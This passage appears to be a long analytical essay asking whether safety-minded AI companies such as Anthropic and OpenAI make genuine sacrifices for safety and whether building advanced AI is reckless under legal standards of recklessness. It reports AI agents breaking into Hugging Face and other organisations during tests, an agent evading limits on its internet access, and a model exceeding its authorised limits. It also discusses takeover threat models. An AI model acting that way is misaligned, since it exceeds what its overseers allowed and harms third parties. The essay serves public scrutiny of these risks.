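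Those who make the argument want more money and talent to go into law and lobbying, so that careless companies have to run the tests too. That would remove the careful company's disadvantage within one country. But a government can't require a test that nobody has invented, and a court is unlikely to punish a company for skipping one that doesn't work. Regulators therefore need the safety research as much as the careful companies do. Until a law exists, researchers can publish their methods and make them cheap to use, so that careless companies are more likely to adopt them.

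## What have safety-minded AI companies given up for safety?

Nielsen once considered joining an AI company and wanted a way to tell which ones were serious about safety. Any company can promise to do the right thing later, so he looked for one that was making real sacrifices now, "including sometimes giving up growth in favour of non-market safety". He uses *non-market safety* to mean protection that a company has no short-term commercial reason to provide.

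In December 2024 Nielsen doubted that any of the leading companies would pass. OpenAI had promised to be open, to remain a non-profit and to answer to a board that put humanity above profit. Anthropic had said it would concentrate on research rather than products that drive the market. He thought neither had kept its word. He also expected companies to keep the safety work that helped them grow and suppress the rest, because the companies that grow fastest win in the long run.

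Two years later, there are many more cases to judge. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a large part of its lead, for its mission. OpenAI has stopped training runs and withheld a model. The main cases up to early December 2026 are below, along with one in which Anthropic gave up a safety promise instead.

| When | Company | What it gave up | What prompted it | Has it ended? |
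|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Almost a week before launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Fear that the model could help people make biological weapons | Yes |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Its promise to pause if safeguards fell behind | Competition | No |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos-class models | The models' skill at hacking | Yes |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Two weeks of some training, and longer for its largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face | Yes |
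| August 2026 | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and several weeks of riskier training | Break-ins by Claude during tests | The training pause has |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and tool use of its most capable models | An agent that got round limits on internet access | At least partly |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November |
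| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic | General release of some frontier models | Weak defences against misuse | Not by 30 November |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | At least six weeks before training its next model, and the time of over 100 staff | A higher safety standard | Not before January |

### The promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. An early test came in February 2025. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, the safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei told the team to take the time it needed, even though the model was about to launch, rivals were rushing to release theirs, and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion.

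Under the policy, a model needed stronger protections if it could substantially help people with basic technical knowledge make such weapons. If Anthropic couldn't add them at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone its release. After almost a week, the testers concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less capable than they had feared, and the company released it. Amodei called the decision to wait painful, but a week is a short delay. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic would look for a danger when it was in a hurry, but much weaker evidence that it would have given up the model if the danger had been real.

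Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on a sceptical software developer's blog, the company replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that one company's pause doesn't make the world safer while the others keep developing quickly. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

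Kaplan's argument is only partly right. In Gan's model of the race, a laboratory that slows down alone still reduces the risk considerably, though far less than all three could together. A promise that lapses whenever a rival is close lapses when the temptation to cut corners is strongest, and the leading American companies are nearly always close to one another. Amodei defends the rewrite as necessary for flexibility. The 2023 policy surely did need revising for models that nobody had seen then, but Anthropic could have revised the tests and thresholds and kept the promise to stop.

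Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it. Tech Trenches doesn't claim that one caused the other, but the timing counts heavily against the company by Nielsen's standard, because the promise required little sacrifice while the models were weak and Anthropic withdrew it as they were becoming dangerous enough for it to matter.

### Keeping finished models off the market

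In the same month, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which were unusually good at hacking. It offered them only to a limited set of partners, who used them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. It released them generally in June, once it had stronger safeguards. Amodei gave this account in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticised the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the reply in full. Amodei thinks the company probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months.

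This is the longest delay in the table and probably the most expensive. Anthropic waited about four months to sell Mythos widely, even though customers would have paid for it and rivals couldn't yet match it. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. But the partners still had a head start over most attackers, which was the purpose of the delay.

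A developer can still use a model that it withholds from the public. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and the company was holding Mythos back for much of that time. The delay therefore protected people from hackers but may not have slowed the development of more powerful models, which is Häggström and Lifland's main worry.

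Anthropic has since held back other models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models but had kept releasing new versions of Mythos and Fable. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the pause covers only some frontier models and will last until Anthropic is better at detecting and preventing misuse. Amodei calls such delays costly, but outsiders would need to know how good the withheld models are to judge how costly.

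A less dramatic example in his reply to Calvin may meet Nielsen's standard better. Anthropic blocks requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and its filters are strict enough to also block a good deal of legitimate biology. Amodei says that biologists joke about the filters and that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising looser ones. He finds this especially frustrating because he trained as a biologist. Customers notice the excess blocking every day, so outsiders can check it more easily than a change to an internal schedule. A selfish company might also want strict filters, since an attack traced to its model could ruin it, but the competitors face the same danger and, if Amodei is right, have chosen to block less.

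Some of Amodei's other examples involve mixed motives. Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, which loses it business, and it supports limits on exporting chips to China, which has caused trouble with industry partners it depends on. The export limits also hold back its foreign rivals. Anthropic backed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular. In February 2026 it took a public stand in a dispute with the US Department of War, which Amodei says could have seriously damaged the company. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive and doubts that any of them was a scheme, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

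### Stopping after something goes wrong

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Other companies soon disclosed break-ins by their own models, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. A Meta model reached the internet during a test and hacked another company. In September, Google reported that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

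OpenAI responded by pausing some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports a two-week pause in training for its next products. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

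OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in training bypassed the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

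A few days later, news broke that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). KTVU adds that OpenAI researchers had raised concerns. But on 19 November, Mowshowitz reported that the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra and another new model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Customers therefore waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for a newer Astra, and OpenAI had evidently resumed at least some of the work it had paused.

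Pauses of this kind are only moderate evidence of concern for safety. A company whose agents have just attacked someone else's computers has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and frightened customers, so even one that cared only about money might pause until it understood what had happened. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and could have released the model anyway.

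Companies can also respond to accidents less openly. Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins four months after they happened, following an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found, but then wrote to Congress that the break-ins were best understood as the result of misconfigured tests rather than evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back.

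### Six weeks before the next model

In November, with no accident prompting the decision, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait until January to begin *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it works. He said the company neither knew of a security incident nor had credible reason to suspect one, and that it would wait longer if necessary.

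Anthropic also gave up staff time for safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run the models. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were following them. The company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which Amodei thinks is typical of what AI tools are now uncovering across the industry. It had also set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal.

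Moving the staff may well be a bigger sacrifice than moving the date, since they would otherwise help make Claude more capable. But part of their work also benefits Anthropic commercially. A thief who copied Claude's weights could misuse the model and also compete with Anthropic without paying to develop it. Better security therefore protects the company's property as well as the public, so only some of it is non-market safety in Nielsen's sense.

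Lifland estimates that the postponement will delay the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the delay. Most of the research that makes AI more capable can continue while one large training run waits. According to UA.News, Amodei concedes in a footnote that smaller-scale research is continuing and will offset part of the delay, but by no means all of it.

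A six-week delay can matter commercially when rivals are a few months apart and still make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland's estimate also leaves out what the reassigned staff might achieve. The delay could be worth far more than three days if they find a serious flaw in how Anthropic trains its models, or less if they mostly finish work they would have done anyway.

*Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether anyone outside Anthropic could confirm the delay. Outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the training start, and the company decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. The piece still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. In June, the company had offered to slow down only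 if all its rivals did the same. This delay had no such condition, which makes it a more serious commitment than the June offer.

If the safety work is unfinished in January and a rival has just released a better model, Anthropic will have to decide whether to wait again. That decision will be harder than the last one because the company will have more to lose by waiting and will have public shareholders.

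### What the companies kept doing

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google had released two new models, Hydrogen and Neon, by 19 November. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable on one broad index of AI capabilities and was three points behind on another. OpenAI had therefore stayed near the front despite two pauses and a shelved model.

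Calvin's criticism of Anthropic was mostly about growth. He pointed out that the company had agreed to buy $500 billion of computing power, set up a team to design its own chips, and used enormous amounts of computing to speed up its own AI research. Amodei replied that all this was ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. That reasonably answers a charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't meet Nielsen's standard, because he thinks a serious company would sometimes give up ordinary growth.

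Amodei's deeper reply relies on the race to the top, which he thinks works best from the frontier. On this view, buying more computing power is part of the safety strategy. But the same reasoning could justify almost any expansion. To make the argument convincing, Anthropic would need to name some growth it could afford but would refuse.

Amodei accepted that the company could have handled three other matters better: the letter to Congress, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and a leaked draft of a federal law. The draft would have overridden significant parts of state AI law and, in Calvin's view, made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Amodei called some of the examples mistakes but thought the past year's costly decisions far outweighed them. He welcomed the criticism and said something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size didn't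 get harsh criticism almost daily.

Some safety researchers think the comparison is too generous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants AI development to stop, wrote a book on the danger. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the book's website, argues that Anthropic benefits from observers "grading on a curve", and that in a normal industry nobody would praise the restraint of a company whose chief executive admitted that it was endangering billions of lives. Tech Trenches reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety has declared that Anthropic is not a safe laboratory. More than a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco.

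Anthropic has given up a lot compared with a company that releases every model as soon as it works, but very little compared with what the danger might require. In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory needs about 17 months of full-time safety research to bring the risk under the ceiling. Anthropic has postponed one training run by six weeks while continuing its other research. Nielsen asked for sacrifices that were both genuine and sufficient, and there is much stronger evidence that the companies' sacrifices were genuine than that they were sufficient.

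### Did investors count the delay as a cost?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest listing in history, which raised about $81 billion. The company was worth $2 trillion during its first day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. The shares rose on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay.

Reports differ on how much:

- Tech Trenches gives a rise of about 7% that morning;
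- Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report of about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading;
- The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, a Bloomberg story, gives more than 10%.

These figures probably describe different moments in the same day, and none of them is a closing price. A rise of 8% to $98.85 implies the shares had closed at about $91.50 on the previous trading day, so the difference between a 7% and a 10% rise is less than $3 a share. The shares had briefly fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before, so part of the rise was a recovery.

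At a valuation of $1.3 trillion, 8% is worth roughly $100 billion. Tech Trenches concludes that the market did not see six weeks as a cost, but the price can't show this. Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its prospectus more than three weeks before the listing, so investors knew about it when they bought their first shares. On 30 November they learned that it would last at least six weeks, and they could also read Amodei's proposals for legislation. The same day, MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic to its global indexes, which forced many funds to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay. The stock had also lost about a third of its value in under two weeks, so it could easily move by 8% for no clear reason.

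Investors might have liked the delay. It could reassure cautious customers, or increase the chance of a law that only large companies can afford to obey. If Anthropic had expected that reaction, the delay would be closer to marketing than to a sacrifice. But Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, so we can't infer much from the warning about the size of the loss. Still, Anthropic told investors about a possible loss before it asked them for money.

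Tech Trenches finds it suspicious that Anthropic's warnings tend to come close to product launches and fundraising, but admits it can't prove anyone planned this. The pattern is weak evidence, because Anthropic launches products and raises money so often. It released models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. Every day from 22 September to 19 November was within 17 days of one of these events, so a warning on a random day would also have looked suspicious.

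Anthropic's sales and its position against its rivals after the postponed model comes out would be a better measure of what the company gave up. Even then, nobody will know how it would have done without the delay.

### What outsiders have been able to judge

Most of the record comes from the companies themselves, which announced the pauses, gave the reasons and decided when to start again. Evaluators working inside the companies could eventually check such claims, but Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not fully provided the employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR has also questioned the methods behind Anthropic's report on the risks of its models, though it agreed that the risk was low.

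The best-known independent grading is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. They relied on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, the highest overall grade. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent catastrophe from AI at least as capable as people. The institute favours slowing AI down and chose the questions, but the panel decided the grades.

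That edition came before nearly everything in the table, including the end of Anthropic's promise to pause. Its grades also didn't measure how much companies gave up. A company can earn a good grade by publishing thorough safety plans that require little sacrifice, while one that quietly cancelled a profitable model might get no credit.

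## Are safety-minded developers reckless?

An AI company that postpones a model by six weeks for safety could still be reckless, just as a driver is still reckless if he slows from 100 km/h to 80 in a street full of children. Whether the company is reckless depends on how much danger remains after the delay and how good its reasons are for carrying on.

Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which many American states have drawn on, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of harm, in a way that grossly deviates from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. People act negligently when they should be aware of such a risk but aren't. The definition of recklessness also works as a moral test, even for someone who thinks no AI executive should be prosecuted.

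### Is it better not to know?

Suppose two companies train equally dangerous models. One has studied its model and estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe, while the other has never considered the risk. If the models kill people, the first company may be reckless, but the second is at most negligent. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains Hawaii's version of the definition, calls negligence the least condemnable state of mind because the person did not notice the risk. So Anthropic's founders might look less culpable if they had never worried about AI.

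There is a case for judging a developer that knows the risk more harshly than one that has never thought about it. Someone who fires a gun she knows is loaded shows a contempt for other people's lives that someone who carelessly assumes it is empty does not. Few AI companies are still unaware of the danger. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so none of them can claim never to have considered it.

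A developer who has considered the danger and dismissed it is a harder case. Simons (2022), in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, compares such people to a speeding driver who is supremely confident that he can avoid a collision. American courts have disagreed about such cases. A man in New York believed he could stop someone's heartbeat and then stab him without hurting him. He put three knives and a hatchet into his victim's chest, and the victim died. The state's highest court held that the jury should have been able to find him merely negligent. A Texas court, however, upheld a conviction for reckless manslaughter after a quick-draw game with a loaded gun, and seems to have thought it irrelevant how small the defendant believed the risk was.

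Simons suggests that knowing of *some* risk could be enough for recklessness, with the jury deciding whether taking that risk was justifiable. That seems the better rule for AI, because otherwise a company could make itself less culpable by hiring only people who are optimistic about the risks.

Thinking about a danger can also help to clear someone, if it gives them good reasons for taking the risk. The lawyer who drafted the Code's definition gave the example of a surgeon who knows an operation is very likely to kill the patient, but reasonably believes the patient has no safer chance. She isn't reckless because her reasons are good, and having thought about the risk would not be enough without them. On Simons's reading of the Code, to be reckless a person has to know that a risk is substantial but doesn't have to know that it is unjustifiable, so a sincere belief that it was worth taking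 is no defence. The legal scholar Joshua Dressler disagrees, and would require proof that the person realised the risk was very likely unjustifiable.

If Simons is right, Amodei's sincerity can't settle whether he is reckless, and other people have to judge whether his reasons are good enough. A developer that has thought about the danger is more culpable if it goes ahead for bad reasons. Having thought about it counts in the developer's favor only if doing so led to safer conduct or produced a reason that others can accept.

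### Is the risk substantial?

A risk can be substantial even when the harm is unlikely. In *People v. Hall* (2000), which Simons cites, a Colorado court gave the example of a revolver with one bullet. Someone who points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger takes a substantial risk, although the chance of death is at most one in six. The court reasoned that a smaller chance is enough when the possible harm is greater.

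Several people who build AI have given estimates near or above one in six. Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports Amodei's from 2025, and International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that of Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, gave his in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), when he moved from the grant-maker to the company. For comparison, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events.

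| Who | What might happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI's future goes "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans within ten years | Above 10% |
| Carlsmith | AI destroys the whole future of the human species | At least 10% |
| AI researchers, median | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, median | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% |
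| AI specialists in the tournament, median | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, median | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

These people were not all estimating the same thing. Amodei's 25% covers any very bad outcome, though it is often quoted as a chance of extinction. The researchers' answers are also inconsistent. They rated extinction from losing control of AI as more likely than extinction from AI by any means, even though the second includes the first. Different researchers answered the two questions, and mentioning loss of control seems to have made extinction easier to imagine. Most of the researchers who received the survey didn't reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

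The superforecasters have the best record on ordinary political questions but have done poorly on AI. They expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2035, but one did so in 2025. Even their estimate is high by the standard of the revolver, because a 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people means about 30 million expected deaths.

A single company is responsible for only part of this. If Anthropic closed and the total risk fell from 10% to 9.9%, its contribution would be a tenth of a percentage point, or about eight million deaths on average, which is still substantial. But if its work makes other companies safer, as Amodei believes, it could be lowering the total risk.

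The risk also comes from systems that don't exist yet. Hubinger says current models are not an extinction threat, and his harshest former colleague agrees, so it would be hard to show that selling today's Claude recklessly endangers humanity. The charge of recklessness is much stronger against building successors when nobody can tell beforehand which will be dangerous.

Some people think the risk is too small for any of this to matter. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has put it below 0.01%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, because organisations take decades to change how they work. That would give people time to notice problems and correct them. Like Pinker, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a meaningful number on the risk of extinction.

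Doubts about the risk estimates don't make the risk small. Someone who can't tell whether a building is empty shouldn't demolish it. The argument that change will be slow is a better defence, because it would give companies reason to expect that mistakes will be recoverable. But it depends on AI not speeding up its own development very much, and that looks like a less safe assumption now than it did in 2025.

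Developers who believe AI is dangerous can't easily defend themselves with the sceptics' argument that it is harmless. If the sceptics are right, Anthropic has endangered nobody, but its leaders were still willing to take what they believed was a serious risk.

### The accusers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think building superintelligence is reckless however carefully a company does it. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow an AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, but nobody knows what goals it has ended up with. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar provided energy, and people later invented sweeteners that provide none. Similarly, an AI could learn goals that produce good behaviour in training but quite different behaviour once it has more power. A superintelligence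 with strange goals would have little reason to keep people alive and would be able to defeat them. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but their methods have to work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone.

On this view, Anthropic's tests and delays hardly matter, because nobody learns from them how to give a superintelligence the right goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the field to alchemy, in which even careful practitioners couldn't make gold.

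Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of disaster, and their argument doesn't justify that. Today's models have learned a good deal from human writing about what people value, and researchers may learn enough from each generation to control the next. But an accusation of recklessness doesn't require near-certainty. Even a 10% chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what happens when a company succeeds is a substantial risk.

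Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, made a similar accusation when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". In remarks quoted by International Business Times, he said that many people at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and so they must get there first. He called entering the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack."

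Coxon's comparison closely resembles the legal distinction between negligence and recklessness. If he is right, many people at OpenAI fail to see a danger they ought to see, while people at Anthropic see it and go ahead. His account explains why the company that talks most about the danger attracts some of the angriest criticism, though it would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic should worry less.

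Coxon had unusually little to gain from saying this. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he left after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. Four months is also a short time to judge a company. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew.

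Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about a week earlier and was about to join METR. He published his reasons three days after Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blames competition more than the people involved. He thinks that every frontier company underinvests in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He says many of his former colleagues are terrified of what they are building.

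Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Benton asks for less, and thinks that holding progress at its present pace could be a win. He also points out that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could currently face antitrust lawsuits. This risk partly excuses companies for not having made such an agreement, but not for failing to ask the government for permission to make one.

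### Disregarded or managed?

The companies can reply that they do not disregard the danger, since they spend a lot of money reducing it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who by then worked at Anthropic, says that safe development depends on progress in safety, evaluation of the risk, and restraint in building more capable systems. Anthropic does a lot of safety research and a fair amount of evaluation, but it has done least on restraint, as the small delays of 2026 show.

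A company can't make up for this just by doing more of the research. A haulage firm with excellent mechanics is still reckless if it sends out a lorry after they report that the brakes don't work. Hubinger's reply to Coxon reads rather like such a report. He said that Anthropic was "trying its best", but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a comparable admission from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

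Both statements could help the companies as well as hurt them. People who wanted to ignore the danger would be unlikely to announce it publicly, and Pachocki added that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. The companies will have managed the risk if they stop before building systems that their own scientists say they can't control. If they build those systems anyway, these statements will be the best evidence that they disregarded the risk.

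Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has said, speaking only for himself, that if he were in charge he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it wanted to. If it might be able to take over the world and might want to, but nobody could be sure, his decision would depend on what a pause would achieve. A pause would be worthwhile if it led governments or rivals to act, but it might not be if everyone dismissed it and kept racing.

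That is a sensible but alarming way to think about consequences. In the uncertain case, which is the most likely, a company following this policy could continue work that it thinks might end in an AI takeover, because stopping would not persuade anyone else to stop. Its justification would then depend entirely on what its rivals were going to do.

### Would others build it anyway?

Benton describes safety researchers as trapped. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he turns it down, it will go to a keener chemist who would advance the research faster.

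Someone who cares only about consequences will tell George to take the job. Williams thought this left out the important fact that George would be the one making the weapons. People have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and they can't transfer that responsibility to whoever would have acted in their place.

Criminal law is closer to Williams. A hired killer can't defend himself by proving that his client had a second killer ready. The philosopher Christopher Kutz extends the idea to groups in *Complicity* (2000). In the bombing of Dresden in 1945, no single aircrew made much difference to the firestorm. If each crew were responsible only for the difference it made, almost nobody would be responsible for destroying the city. Kutz argues that people who knowingly play their part in a joint project share responsibility for the result. AI companies are rivals, so they don't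 share a project as an air force does, but the problem is the same. If five companies each say that the other four would have built superintelligence anyway, they all have an excuse for a danger they created together.

Still, ignoring what would happen otherwise would be too strict. Suppose George could join the laboratory and quietly make the weapons less lethal. Most people would think better of him for taking the job if he really did this and the laboratory would otherwise have hired someone else. Likewise, the claim that others would build AI anyway excuses a developer only if that developer leaves the world safer than its replacement would have. George slows the research by taking a keener man's place, but Anthropic joined its rivals instead of replacing one, and it probably sped up its field.

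Developers also have to show that others would take their place if they held back. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* observes that people who work on aligning AI are enthusiastic about making huge efforts to overcome huge technical difficulties, yet many of them treat the difficulty of slowing AI down as a reason not to try. It isn't obvious that the political problem is harder than the technical one. In 2025 Amodei wrote that people couldn't stop AI's progress but could steer it. By September 2026 he was asking everyone to slow down, and the heads of rival companies said they agreed. More restraint was evidently possible than the claim that AI's progress is inevitable had suggested, though agreeing in public is much easier than slowing down.

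A person who helped to create an emergency has a weaker claim to be excused by it. Many American states recognise a "choice of evils" defence, which allows someone to break the law to prevent a greater harm, but in some states a person who recklessly caused the situation can lose that defence. If OpenAI's founders argue that the race left them no choice, they also need to explain their part in starting it. Anthropic's founders entered the race later, but several of them had built GPT-3.

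### Compared with whom?

The Code's standard is how a law-abiding person would behave "in the actor's situation", and much depends on what counts as part of that situation. If it includes a race against less careful rivals, continuing may be the best a decent person could do. If it doesn't, the comparison is with people in other dangerous industries. A nuclear engineer who told regulators that her reactor had a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that she had no plan to prevent it, would not get permission to switch it on.

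Being more careful than their competitors isn't enough to protect the companies from the charge of recklessness. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather forecast, and few tugs at the time carried one. An appeals court found the owners liable anyway, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. The case was about civil negligence, but the reasoning applies at least as well when the danger is greater.

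Amodei's best defence is that the comparison with a reactor is unfair. Nobody dies because one more reactor stays off, whereas people are dying now of diseases that AI might cure. If, as he believes, a careful developer can make the risk much smaller, and if an authoritarian state would otherwise build AI with fewer precautions, his position is closer to the surgeon's. In Jones's and Bostrom's models, large enough gains in lifespan can justify even a 10% risk to the people who would live longer.

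But the surgeon operates because the patient has no safer option, and Amodei says humanity has one, since an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. A surgeon who believed that delay could make an operation much safer would be wrong to operate now, unless a worse surgeon would otherwise do it first. Amodei's defence against the charge of recklessness therefore depends much more on what his rivals would do than on his hopes for medicine.

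Carlsmith defends only the choice to work at such a company, and he agrees with much of the accusation. He thinks no developer, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence at a level of risk that "a prudent and coordinated civilization would accept." He also thinks the benefits of advanced AI don't currently justify the danger, and that no private company should be in a position to impose that danger on everyone alive. He supports the right kind of global prohibition until people know much more about how to build such systems safely.

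Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway, to help decide what character Claude should have and how it should behave. This is consistent with his concerns, just as a doctor can treat the wounded in a war she thinks is unjust, because the war would go on without her and her patients would be worse off. If companies are going to build powerful AI, it matters a great deal what values those systems have, and it is better for someone who takes the danger seriously to work on that. Carlsmith also thinks Anthropic should perhaps drop out of the race on its own at some point, and employees who agree could help make that happen.

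Carlsmith's case is harder than the doctor's, because a well-behaved Claude is also a better product, and Anthropic spends the money it earns on building more powerful models. He also had to decide whether to accept shares in the company, which would lose value if it put safety first at great cost. He accepted them for the time being, for reasons that included what he could give away and his family's security. He was open about the conflict of interest and said that he wanted to remain able to leave comfortably. One commenter on his post objected that people can't reliably detect how money affects their judgement. That worry is reasonable, and it applies more strongly to the executives, who own more shares and make the decisions.

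Carlsmith's defence may justify his decision to join Anthropic, but it does little to justify Anthropic's decision to keep developing AI. His argument relies on the company continuing whether or not he joins, and Anthropic can't use that argument because it decides whether to continue.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

A farmer in Kenya can't refuse the risk from a model trained in California the way a patient can refuse surgery, even if a calculation shows that the risk is worth taking.

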